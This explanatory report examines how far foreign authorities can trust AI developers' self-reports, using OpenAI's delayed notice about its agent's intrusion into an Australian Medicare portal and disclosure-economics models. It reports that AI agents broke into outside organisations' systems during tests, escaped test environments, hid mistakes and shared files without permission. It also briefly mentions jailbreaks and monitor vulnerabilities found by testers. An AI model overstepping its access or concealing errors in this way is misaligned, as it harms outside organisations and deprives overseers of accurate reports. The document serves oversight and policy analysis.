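# Credibility of AI developers' self-reports to foreign governments and international bodies

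## What AI developers report abroad and what makes a report believable

Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have their headquarters in the United States. People use their models in nearly every country, and in 2026 some of their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests. Governments elsewhere therefore want to know what a new model can do, how well its safeguards hold and what has gone wrong with it. Most of the evidence is in the developer's logs and test results. Foreign governments learn of it largely through self-reports, in which a developer gives an authority information about its own models, safeguards or incidents.

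The receiving authority is the government body or international organisation that gets such a report. A home regulator is a national or state authority in the country where the developer has its headquarters and main assets.

An authority that receives developers' reports can lack facts even when it has strong legal powers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told journalists that the Commission had incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic but no overall view of what had happened. She added that it had learned of some cases through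 the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

### Four kinds of self-report

An incident notice informs an authority that something has gone wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI sent one to the Australian government about an agent that had broken into a government health-statistics site in June. The notice went to a generic e-mail inbox that staff check only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Laws and codes usually require notices only for a "serious incident", which regimes define differently, and may also specify what a notice must contain. The EU's Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, requires the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and the root cause, according to Future of Life Institute's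 *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

Capability and risk reports describe a model rather than an event. Before placing a model on the market, developers that have signed the Code must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report covering the model's characteristics, the developer's assessment of its risks and the measures against them, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report must also describe how the model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not specify which facts about internal use the report must include. Two developers could therefore meet the requirement with very different amounts of detail.

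Descriptions of safety policy cover a company's general practices, such as who approves a release, what tests come first and how it handles a warning. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that at the end of July 2026, just before the AI Office's powers took effect, OpenAI published an outline of how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code.

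When a developer answers an authority's questions, it chooses the wording but not the subject. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first requests for information, which are formal written demands for documents or answers. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful ones, got extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. After the companies replied, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in early November, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

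Outsiders can check some of these far more easily than others. An incident notice usually contains dates and often involves a victim with its own records. A statement that "our safety team reviews every major release" describes a process that involves nobody outside the company, and a report can contain many pages of such statements without including anything an outsider could contradict.

### The channels in late 2026

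| Channel | Who receives the report | Voluntary or mandatory | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | AI Office of the European Commission | The Act is mandatory; the Code is optional | Serious incidents; answers to requests for information; for Code signatories, a Model Report before market release |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | OECD | Voluntary | Policies and practices for managing risk |
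| Dealings with foreign AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | The institute | Voluntary | Whatever the two sides agree, including access to unreleased safeguards for testing |
| Australia's planned regime | Australian Government, with a new regulator to enforce the rules | Voluntary now; mandatory if Parliament passes the planned law | Incidents; published safety and security frameworks |
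| California's SB 53 (home channel) | State of California | Mandatory | Among other things, quarterly summaries of risk assessments for internal use of models |
| New York's RAISE Act (home channel) | State of New York | Mandatory from 1 January 2027 | Periodic non-public reports |

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers in the EU may ignore the Code and show in some other way that they comply with the Act. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that developers who follow the Code comply with the Act, which reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty. Article 55(1) of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents, whether or not they have signed the Code.

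It is unclear whether that duty covers the best-known incidents of 2026, which happened during internal tests. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model enters the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Legal experts doubt that it covers these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays reporting by Euronews. A Commission official thinks the Act can apply once a model breaks out of its test environment and the effects reach the EU market. Virkkunen said that companies always have to report incidents and that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. While the question remains open, a developer has an arguable legal reason to leave out a test incident, and officials should not take silence about tests to mean that none went wrong.

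Voluntary channels differ a good deal in how much they reveal. Under the Hiroshima framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025, companies answer structured questions about their practices under the 11 actions of a G7 code of conduct. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and a second version is open to a wider range of organisations. Safety institutes can learn more by working with companies directly. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK institute and its American counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests or answers. According to Charnock and colleagues, government testers found ways around them, including "universal jailbreaks" (prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. The testers could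 examine the safeguards themselves instead of relying on a description, but only because the companies had agreed.

Australia plans to make reporting mandatory, and its government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Both companies acknowledged to its parliament in October 2026 that they currently decide whether to notify, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to report data breaches by their agents, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government's announcement gives no start date and no threshold for which companies or models the rules would cover, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee has since suggested that companies training their models offshore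 could meet the requirement for independent evaluation through the international network of safety institutes. If Parliament adopts this suggestion, Australia would rely on other countries' examiners for much of its information.

The table includes the two American state laws for comparison. "NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce" (WXXI News, October 2026) gives the starting date of New York's law. California's law, SB 53, requires quarterly summaries about models used inside the company, which foreign authorities are least able to observe. Charnock and colleagues find that SB 53 has the same gap as the European Code: it does not specify which facts about internal deployments the summaries must contain.

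### Three tests, and three ways to fail them

An official can judge any self-report by whether it is accurate, complete and timely. A report is accurate if what it leads a careful reader to believe is true. It is complete if it includes every fact the developer knows that would change what the authority does next. It is timely if it arrives soon after the developer learned those facts, while the authority can still act on them.

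A developer can fail these tests without writing a false sentence. It can make a report incomplete by omitting a relevant fact, or delay reporting a fact it already knows. It can also frame true statements in a way that misleads, which is why the test of accuracy applies to the reader's conclusion as well as to each sentence. The AI Act's rules on requests for information similarly allow fines for information that is "incorrect, incomplete or misleading", so literal truth is not a full defence. A developer can also lie outright, but a single internal document can prove a lie, while the developer can defend a misleading emphasis as a matter of judgement.

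An invented example shows how much room there is. Suppose that a developer sends this notice to a foreign authority on 30 June:

> On 14 May our monitoring system flagged an agent that had connected to an outside server during an internal test. We stopped the test within 40 minutes of the alert. We then reviewed 2,000 comparable runs and found no further use of the same network route. We have no evidence that the agent copied personal data. We have closed the route and informed the server's operator.

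Most readers would picture one brief escape and a company that caught it at once, checked for others and cleaned up. Suppose, though, that the company's files show that the agent first reached the server on 2 April and kept connecting to it for six weeks before the alert. Staff reviewed 2,000 of the test's 90,000 runs, and in five of those they reviewed, agents reached the internet by a different route. The company kept no logs of outgoing traffic before 10 May. It told the server's operator on 29 June, the day before it wrote to the authority.

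Every sentence of the notice is still accurate. The 40 minutes measure the company's response to the alert, not how long the agent was loose. The phrase "the same network route" excludes the five other escapes. "No evidence" is true because for most of the period nobody had recorded any. The company sent the notice 47 days after the alert, which the reader can work out only by comparing the first date with the one at the top of the letter.

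The missing total matters most, because without it the reader cannot tell a thorough search from a cursory one. A real disclosure by Anthropic included this total. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and reported three incidents of unauthorised access, according to Hardwareluxx. An official can see from that figure how wide the search was, but not how likely the method was to catch an incident in any given run.

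Developers tend to frame their capability reports and safety policies through the definitions they choose. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers still partly set the terms by which the AI Office judges them. They decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose that these are decisions. A company can therefore truthfully write that a model passed all its safety tests when the company chose both the tests and the pass mark. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would help officials spot a generous definition, but it would do little about test results that a developer never mentions.

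### Concealment and ignorance

A report can also be wrong because the developer does not know the facts. Virkkunen said the Commission's picture has gaps partly because companies, and not only these two, are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. Anthropic's experience supports her. It found its three incidents when it reviewed old test runs after OpenAI's case had become public. If a foreign authority had asked a little earlier whether Anthropic's models had ever entered other organisations' systems during tests, an honest "not to our knowledge" would have left that authority with a false belief. Charnock and colleagues cite another sign that developers' own monitoring is incomplete. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

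Concealment begins when a developer knows something and withholds it. A developer may first be unaware of an incident and then delay reporting it. OpenAI has said that it learned of the Australian break-in only in August, so by its own account it was unaware of the break-in for weeks and then delayed reporting it until its September message. An official who wants to judge a company's honesty therefore needs to know both when the event happened and when the company discovered it.

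The remedy also depends on whether a company is withholding a fact or never learned it. The threat of fines may persuade a company to disclose what it knows, but it cannot produce a log that nobody kept. If fines apply only to knowing falsehoods, they can even do harm, because the company that investigates least runs the least risk. The EU Code partly addresses this problem by requiring signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to give users, downstream developers and other third parties a clear way to report them. However, most of these sources are outside the company, and an agent that misbehaves unnoticed inside a test environment would leave no trace in any of them.

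When a developer reports that it found nothing, the official has to ask whether its search would have caught a problem if there were one. The report is good evidence if the company logged all outgoing traffic and searched all of it. A company that checked only a few runs by hand could honestly report finding nothing and still have missed a problem.

### What makes a report believable

The wording of a report is weak evidence on its own, since a company with something to hide can copy the tone, length and technical detail of a report from a company with nothing to hide. A statement is believable when making it falsely would probably harm the developer. Officials can judge this for each statement by asking who would notice if it were false, how soon, and what the consequences would be for the company.

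Two claims from the same imaginary letter show why credibility depends on whether outsiders can check a claim. "We informed the operator of the server on 29 June" is easy to believe because one telephone call to the operator would expose a lie. "Our monitoring covers all internal agents" may be just as true, but if it were false, probably no one outside the company would find out for years. An official has good reason to rely on the first at once and treat the second as an open question, even if the company has an excellent reputation. Written claims do gain some value over time because, as Charnock and colleagues note, disclosures create a record against which others can later assess the company's claims and practices. A developer that gives specific dates and numbers therefore takes a risk that a vague one avoids.

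A receiving authority can change these odds by setting deadlines, asking precise questions and cross-checking answers against data that the developer does not control. It can also spot-check records and systems, require third-party attestation (a signed statement by an outside examiner that specified claims are true) and penalise false statements.

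## A late report: OpenAI's agents on Australian government websites

OpenAI's notice to Australia about the June break-in is unusually well documented. In November 2026 the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* builds a timeline from them. An official can compare what the company first told the authorities with what it later said in public, and see how slowly the message was passed on within the government.

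### The access and its discovery

The model was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. During training and evaluation, the company gave it research questions to answer from published statistics. One was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for aggregate figures run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in the United States), the model got past the portal's restrictions and read material that was not public.

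The portal is separate from the systems that handle individual Medicare claims. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at the time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it began searching "billions" of old training and evaluation runs, and it found the Australian activity in mid-August. The released documents show that its security team had recorded the Medicare incident internally by 12 August. Services Australia does not seem to have noticed anything either, since its staff were still checking on 14 September whether the weakness OpenAI had described was real. The break-in might well have stayed unknown if the Hugging Face incident had not prompted a search.

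### The first notice

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, Australian time, to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. In it, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and disclosed that one of its models had found the weakness and used it to read parts of the portal's internal files and settings. OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence. It also said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

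Eighteen days later OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology with a fuller account. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of it. In this account, the model had retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics" from Services Australia.

OpenAI may have found the credentials between the two texts, or its staff may have used that word for different things in each. The difference mattered to the agency because an organisation that has lost credentials should replace them quickly, while a weakness through which nothing sensitive was taken is less urgent. Officials should treat "no evidence" in a first notice as a provisional finding. They should also ask the developer to write again if a later finding contradicts an earlier one, and to point out the change.

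The apology also described activity at three other organisations:

- The New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research: a model used the bureau's public crime-mapping tool and received configuration data and logs as well as public statistics.
- The Victorian Department of Health: agents retrieved configuration data and aggregate survey statistics from a reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible.
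- The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare: agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and separate attempts to get round access controls failed.

OpenAI reported no access to individual medical or crime records at any of the four. Its account was still less reassuring than the minister's four days earlier. When the government disclosed the incident, Marles said the contacts with these three sites appeared "entirely normal", with only public information accessed.

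OpenAI's public statements also make it hard to tell when each organisation was notified. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes a spokesperson as saying "We notified the organizations", which doesn't distinguish between the four victims. An authority that receives a notice covering several victims should ask for the date each one was notified.

### Where the time went

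| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to discovery | 18 June to 12 August | 55 days | Apparently nobody |
| Discovery to notice | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email unread | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours | OpenAI |
| Email read to Prime Minister's office informed | 11 to about 19 September | About 8 days | OpenAI, Services Australia and, later, other agencies |
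| Prime Minister's office informed to public disclosure | About 19 to 24 September | About 5 days | OpenAI and the government |

The first two rows add up to 84 days, but the actual time was about a day shorter because the count uses the American date for the access and the Australian date for the email. The documents show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, but it may have known earlier. It was therefore unaware for at most 55 days and knew for at least 29 days before telling Australia.

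About two-thirds of the delay therefore came before the company knew about the activity, and only better monitoring, not faster reporting, would have shortened that part. OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim.

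The 29 days are harder to excuse. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By then, the incident had been in the security team's records for about three weeks. Altman may not have known about it, but OpenAI had few better opportunities to inform the government than a meeting with the deputy prime minister.

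Australia then added to the delay. Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, during its daily check of the inbox. On Monday the agency's chief information security officer gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Știrile ProTV article relaying the BBC, reports that the message took several days to reach the Australian Cyber Security Centre and that a minister heard before the Prime Minister did. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. The institute was probably the body best placed to see that the email described something new.

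OpenAI bears some of the blame for those nine days, since it chose the address and described a vulnerability rather than an intrusion by its own model. Services Australia's staff seem to have handled the email as the ordinary technical tip it resembled, but they had the essential fact from the first afternoon. A receiving authority can fix this part of the problem without help from developers, by giving them one address that staff watch at all hours and sending any report of an AI agent's intrusion straight to the national cyber and AI bodies.

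### Why OpenAI waited

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the break-in on 24 September in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the break-in and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese replied that the company had taken "way too long" and had reported it through an unacceptable channel. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister whose responsibilities include technology, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met these requirements, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which relays reporting by Australia's ABC.

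OpenAI had a plausible reason to wait, but the delay did little to improve its report. A search of billions of runs will produce false alarms, and a government that receives many of them will stop reading them. An early notice can also contain errors that send the victim looking in the wrong place. But after 29 days OpenAI still sent a partial account, and its own later statement contradicted that account on credentials. Meanwhile, Services Australia could have been securing the portal and checking its own records, neither of which required OpenAI to finish its investigation.

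OpenAI has since adopted this view. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. He also said it had been trying to work out a standard for its voluntary actions and should probably have talked to more people about how to do it.

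There is one early sign that the promise had an effect. The week before the hearing, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. This is only one case, and the company was under intense pressure in Australia that week. An official would also want to know whether the 48 hours ran from the intrusion or from its discovery.

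More late reports may follow, because OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. Kwon's promise depends on when OpenAI's staff discovered an intrusion, so a notice in December about an intrusion in January, for example, would not by itself break it. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified at the same hearing that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no evidence of similar breaches of Australian government websites.

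### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

On 16 September, after its email to Services Australia but before Albanese's disclosure, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out voluntary rules for reporting such events. The company defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee may flag a possible case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish.

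Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for disclosing cases. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including any that may require the company to notify a third party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

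The Australian incident, which involved four outside organisations, would presumably have gone the same way. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email. On the slow track, OpenAI could have fully complied with the framework and still written on 10 September. Both targets are for publication, not for notifying the victim. The framework therefore sets no deadline for telling a foreign government that an agent has entered its systems, although that government needs one more urgently than the public does.

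OpenAI also decides which agent activity counts as a reportable incident. The company had earlier kept quiet about agents that took over a dormant German wiki. After Reuters reported the activity, OpenAI said that it did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI said it would develop criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a breach. Where it sets that threshold matters to foreign agencies. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, for example, agents tried and failed to get round access controls. The institute could reasonably want to know about the attempt, even though a company could reasonably say that there was no breach to report.

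OpenAI released six cases with the framework, including ones in which models hid mistakes, uploaded files to the internet in order to cite them, and shared files with other agents without permission. The Medicare break-in was not among them, though the company had known of it for at least five weeks. There was a decent reason to hold it back, since Services Australia was still examining the weakness and publicity could have attracted other intruders. OpenAI also warned readers that the six were neither a full account of known cases nor evidence of how often such behaviour occurs. Still, a foreign official who relied on them that week for a picture of the company's recent problems would have missed an intrusion into a government system.

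The framework is OpenAI's own policy, and the company can change it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI pointed out that the industry has no common disclosure standard and said it hoped to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. It was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

### What Australia has decided

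On 10 November Albanese announced that his government had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. He listed compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour among them. Developers do not yet have to report, though some headlines gave the impression that they do. The bill that would require reporting is not due in Parliament until 2027, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard.

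Press accounts differ on what the review recommended. The Guardian, as relayed in UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, reported that the review asked the government to *consider* mandatory reporting within set time limits. The BBC, as relayed by Știrile ProTV, reported that it recommended mandatory reporting outright. If the Guardian's wording is right, accepting the recommendation would commit the government only to considering a reporting duty, and the Prime Minister's remarks would be the firmer promise.

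UA.News lists six obligations that the government will consider for AI companies:

- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- report incidents to the government quickly
- allow independent evaluation of models
- publish safety frameworks
- respond to changes in standards and rules

A new AI safety regulator would oversee security controls, evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties. The review also asked officials to look at new criminal offences. Head Topics reported that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences because its agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

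The government has not said how long companies will have to report an incident, though those that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. It is also unclear when the reporting period would start. If it starts at discovery, the rule would have covered the 29 days after discovery in the Medicare case, but not the 55 days before it. The timetable also appears to have slipped, since in late September the government had intended to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. The method of reporting may be settled sooner, because Albanese said the national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would mandate a proper way of notifying the government of incidents.

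## Working out what a developer gains by omitting, delaying or framing

No Australian law specified when OpenAI should write to Services Australia or what the email should contain, so the company decided both. Other developers have similar freedom whenever an authority cannot easily check their reports. An official can often predict where a report will be weak by comparing what the company would lose by being honest with what it risks by holding something back. Economists have modelled this comparison since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers and buyers, but much of their reasoning also applies to companies and regulators.

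### Why silence should reveal bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) described a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may not lie about the number, but he may leave a box unlabelled or write only "at least three". Grossman argued that he does best to state the true number. A buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty.

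Suppose that three AI developers have each measured what share of dangerous requests their filters block. Developer A's filters block 95%, B's 80% and C's 60%. A foreign authority does not know which developer has which result and considers each result equally likely for any developer. It plans to impose stricter conditions on developers with weaker filters. If all three stay silent, the authority will assume that each blocks the average, about 78%, so A gains by disclosing its 95%. The authority can then work out that the other two average 70%, so B gains by disclosing its 80%. The authority can then infer C's 60% even if C stays silent.

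Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result with a model meant to cover regulated firms as well as salesmen. The receiver assumes the worst about anything the sender withholds, so the sender discloses everything. However, Milgrom assumed that the receiver can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few authorities could do for an AI developer. Grossman's argument also requires claims that outsiders can check easily, such as a diamond's weight. A doctor's claim to be the best in the world is too vague to check, and so is a developer's claim that "our safeguards are robust".

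### Why developers can stay silent anyway

A silent developer may have nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold even facts whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has the information. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) explains that sellers with no information cannot prove they have none, so sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

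In the filter example, suppose there is a 50% chance that any given developer never ran the test. A and B still disclose their results if they have them. C withholds its result because silence makes it look 14 points better than it is. Three-quarters of silent developers are now ones that never ran the test, so the authority should estimate that a silent developer blocks about 74%. Developers that really have no result look slightly worse than they should. Authorities face the same problem with incidents during tests. Before Anthropic searched its old runs and found three break-ins, an authority could not have told from the company's silence whether the company knew of them.

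Disclosure can also harm the developer, a case that the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983. Suppose that all three developers have run the test, but that disclosing a result does as much harm as looking 12 points worse. A still discloses. B does not, because disclosure would leave it with the equivalent of 68%, while the authority treats B and C as 70% if both stay silent. The authority then can't tell that B is decent and C is poor, and assuming the worst about both would be unfair to B.

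Charnock and colleagues note that figures on computing power could reveal a company's research strategy or an unannounced training run, and that details of monitoring systems could help attackers. They suggest giving the public a summary and regulators the details through secure channels. This would reduce both risks, but regulators could still find the company's practices inadequate. So if a developer refuses to share a fact even on secure terms that meet its stated concerns, it may be more worried about the regulator's reaction than about its trade secrets.

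In all these examples the developer may stay silent but cannot lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) instead studies a sender who can say anything to a receiver who cannot check it. It shows that the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and that reports can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

Suppose that a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the developer always wants the authority to treat it as 10 points lower than it is. If the authority believed exact figures, a developer with a risk of 50 would report 40, so the authority would soon stop relying on such figures. The developer can credibly report only whether the risk is below or above 70. The authority then treats the risk as 35 or 85, the middle of each range. A developer with a risk of exactly 70 wants it treated as 60, which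 is 25 points from both 35 and 85, so it has no preference between the two reports. Below 70 it prefers the lower range and above 70 the higher, so it reports the true range. If it wanted the risk treated as only 5 points lower, it could credibly use three ranges.

Broad categories such as "low" and "moderate" are therefore not always evasive. A precise figure should not be more convincing to an official than a rough one if nobody will ever be able to check it.

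### A rule for predicting concealment

A legal duty to disclose does not end the calculation. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms weigh the costs and benefits of complying even when they face penalties for withholding information. In its simplest form, the rule is that a developer conceals a fact when

D > p(qF + R)

- D is the cost of disclosing the fact.
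- p is the chance that someone discovers the concealment.
- q is the chance that the authority then manages to collect a fine.
- F is the fine.
- R is everything else the company loses on discovery, such as contracts and trust, including losses that an honest report would have caused anyway.

The table works through three invented cases, in millions of dollars, with D at 20, F at 100 and R at 30.

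| Case | p | q | Expected loss from concealing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 × (50 + 30) = 16 | Conceals |
| Discovery more likely | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 × (50 + 30) = 24 | Reports |
| Fine certain to be collected | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × (100 + 30) = 26 | Reports |

With the other starting values unchanged, the developer would change its mind if the chance of discovery rose above 25% or the fine rose above 140 million. If the authority could never collect a fine, the chance of discovery would have to exceed two-thirds. Better detection raises both parts of the expected loss, while better collection raises only the expected fine. This difference matters to foreign authorities, which may struggle to collect fines.

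Officials will rarely know any of these numbers, but they can usually rank the facts in a report by how much disclosure would hurt and how likely discovery is. The following rankings are rough judgements:

| Fact | Cost of disclosing | Chance of discovery if concealed | Weakness to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at an outside organisation with good logs | High | Fairly high | Delay |
| Escape within a test environment, with no outside victim | High | Low | Omission |
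| Poor result on one of many safety tests | Moderate | Low | Framing |
| Release date of a public model | Low | Very high | Little or none |

An incident can go unnoticed even when it has a victim outside the company. Services Australia apparently had not noticed the Medicare intrusion when OpenAI wrote to it, so a developer might have judged that concealing it carried little risk.

The rule treats a company as one calculating person. In practice, engineers may know about an incident while lawyers decide what to report, and some executives will report simply because the law requires it. An official can use a high D and a low p to decide where to look harder, but they are not evidence that a particular company has hidden anything.

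The rule also assumes that a developer gains the same from silence whatever the penalty. In Dye's 2017 model, a seller discloses less often when damages rise or when an auditor, reporter or other investigator is more likely to catch the seller withholding an estimate from buyers. This is plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for something the seller has kept quiet about. Regulators don't buy anything, and fines don't compensate them, so the result may not apply to them directly. But a regulator could make a similar mistake if it assumed that heavy fines had forced developers to disclose everything and treated silence as good news.

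### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

Many enforcement systems punish offenders less if they come forward. In Kaplow and Shavell's model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), an offender reports only if the reduced penalty is no greater than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the full penalty is 100 million and the chance of detection is 20%, the reduced penalty can be at most 20 million.

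If an authority sets the reduced penalty at exactly 20 million, offenders expect to lose as much as before, so deterrence stays the same. The authority also saves the cost of investigating those who have reported. The discount needs to be largest when detection is least likely, so a company that reports an incident before anyone suspects it should get a much larger reduction than one that reports after the authority has gathered evidence. Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts in use were often too small. They added that some offenders would still keep quiet because they underestimate the penalty, do not realise what they have done or know that their own case would be unusually hard to detect.

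An AI developer also pays the cost of disclosure, D, which makes leniency less effective. In the starting case, the expected loss from concealment is 16 million and disclosure costs 20 million, so the developer would stay silent even if the authority waived the penalty entirely. If the chance of discovery were 30%, the expected loss would be 24 million, and the developer would report if the reduced penalty were no more than 4 million. Australia's planned protection for companies that report on time may therefore do little to encourage reporting of incidents that outsiders are unlikely to find.

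### Why a developer may prefer not to look

A company that must report what it finds has a reason to investigate less. Dye points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can avoid liability either by disclosing what he learns or by not learning it.

In the case with a 30% chance of discovery, suppose that an incident has happened but the developer does not yet know about it. If the developer searches, finds the incident and reports it, it loses 20 million. If it does not search, there is a 30% chance that an outsider finds the incident, which would cost the developer 30 million in lost business and trust. It would pay no fine, because it withheld nothing it knew, so its expected loss is 9 million. Since this is less than 20 million, even a developer that would report every incident it found is better off not searching.

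If the law also fined developers for failing to search, not searching would cost a developer an expected 24 million, and searching would be worth the money if it was cheap enough. To rule out token searches, the law would have to specify which logs a developer must keep and how thoroughly it must search them.

*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2016) models an agency that looks for withheld information and fines firms that hid it. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from seeking information. More monitoring can therefore do harm even if it costs nothing, and the best fine may be below the maximum.

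Merck withdrew the arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Investigators later found that the company had failed to warn of the drug's dangers before the withdrawal. After several scandals over selective reporting, a 2007 US law required companies to report basic results within a year of completing a trial. A rule like this makes it harder to hide the results of a finished trial, but it may discourage a company from starting a trial whose result it fears.

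Charnock and colleagues raise the same concern about AI. Pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. But a company that looks for flaws can fix them before they cause larger and more public failures. OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old runs only after the Hugging Face break-in, when they had more reason to expect questions about other incidents.

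### Delay as the value of waiting

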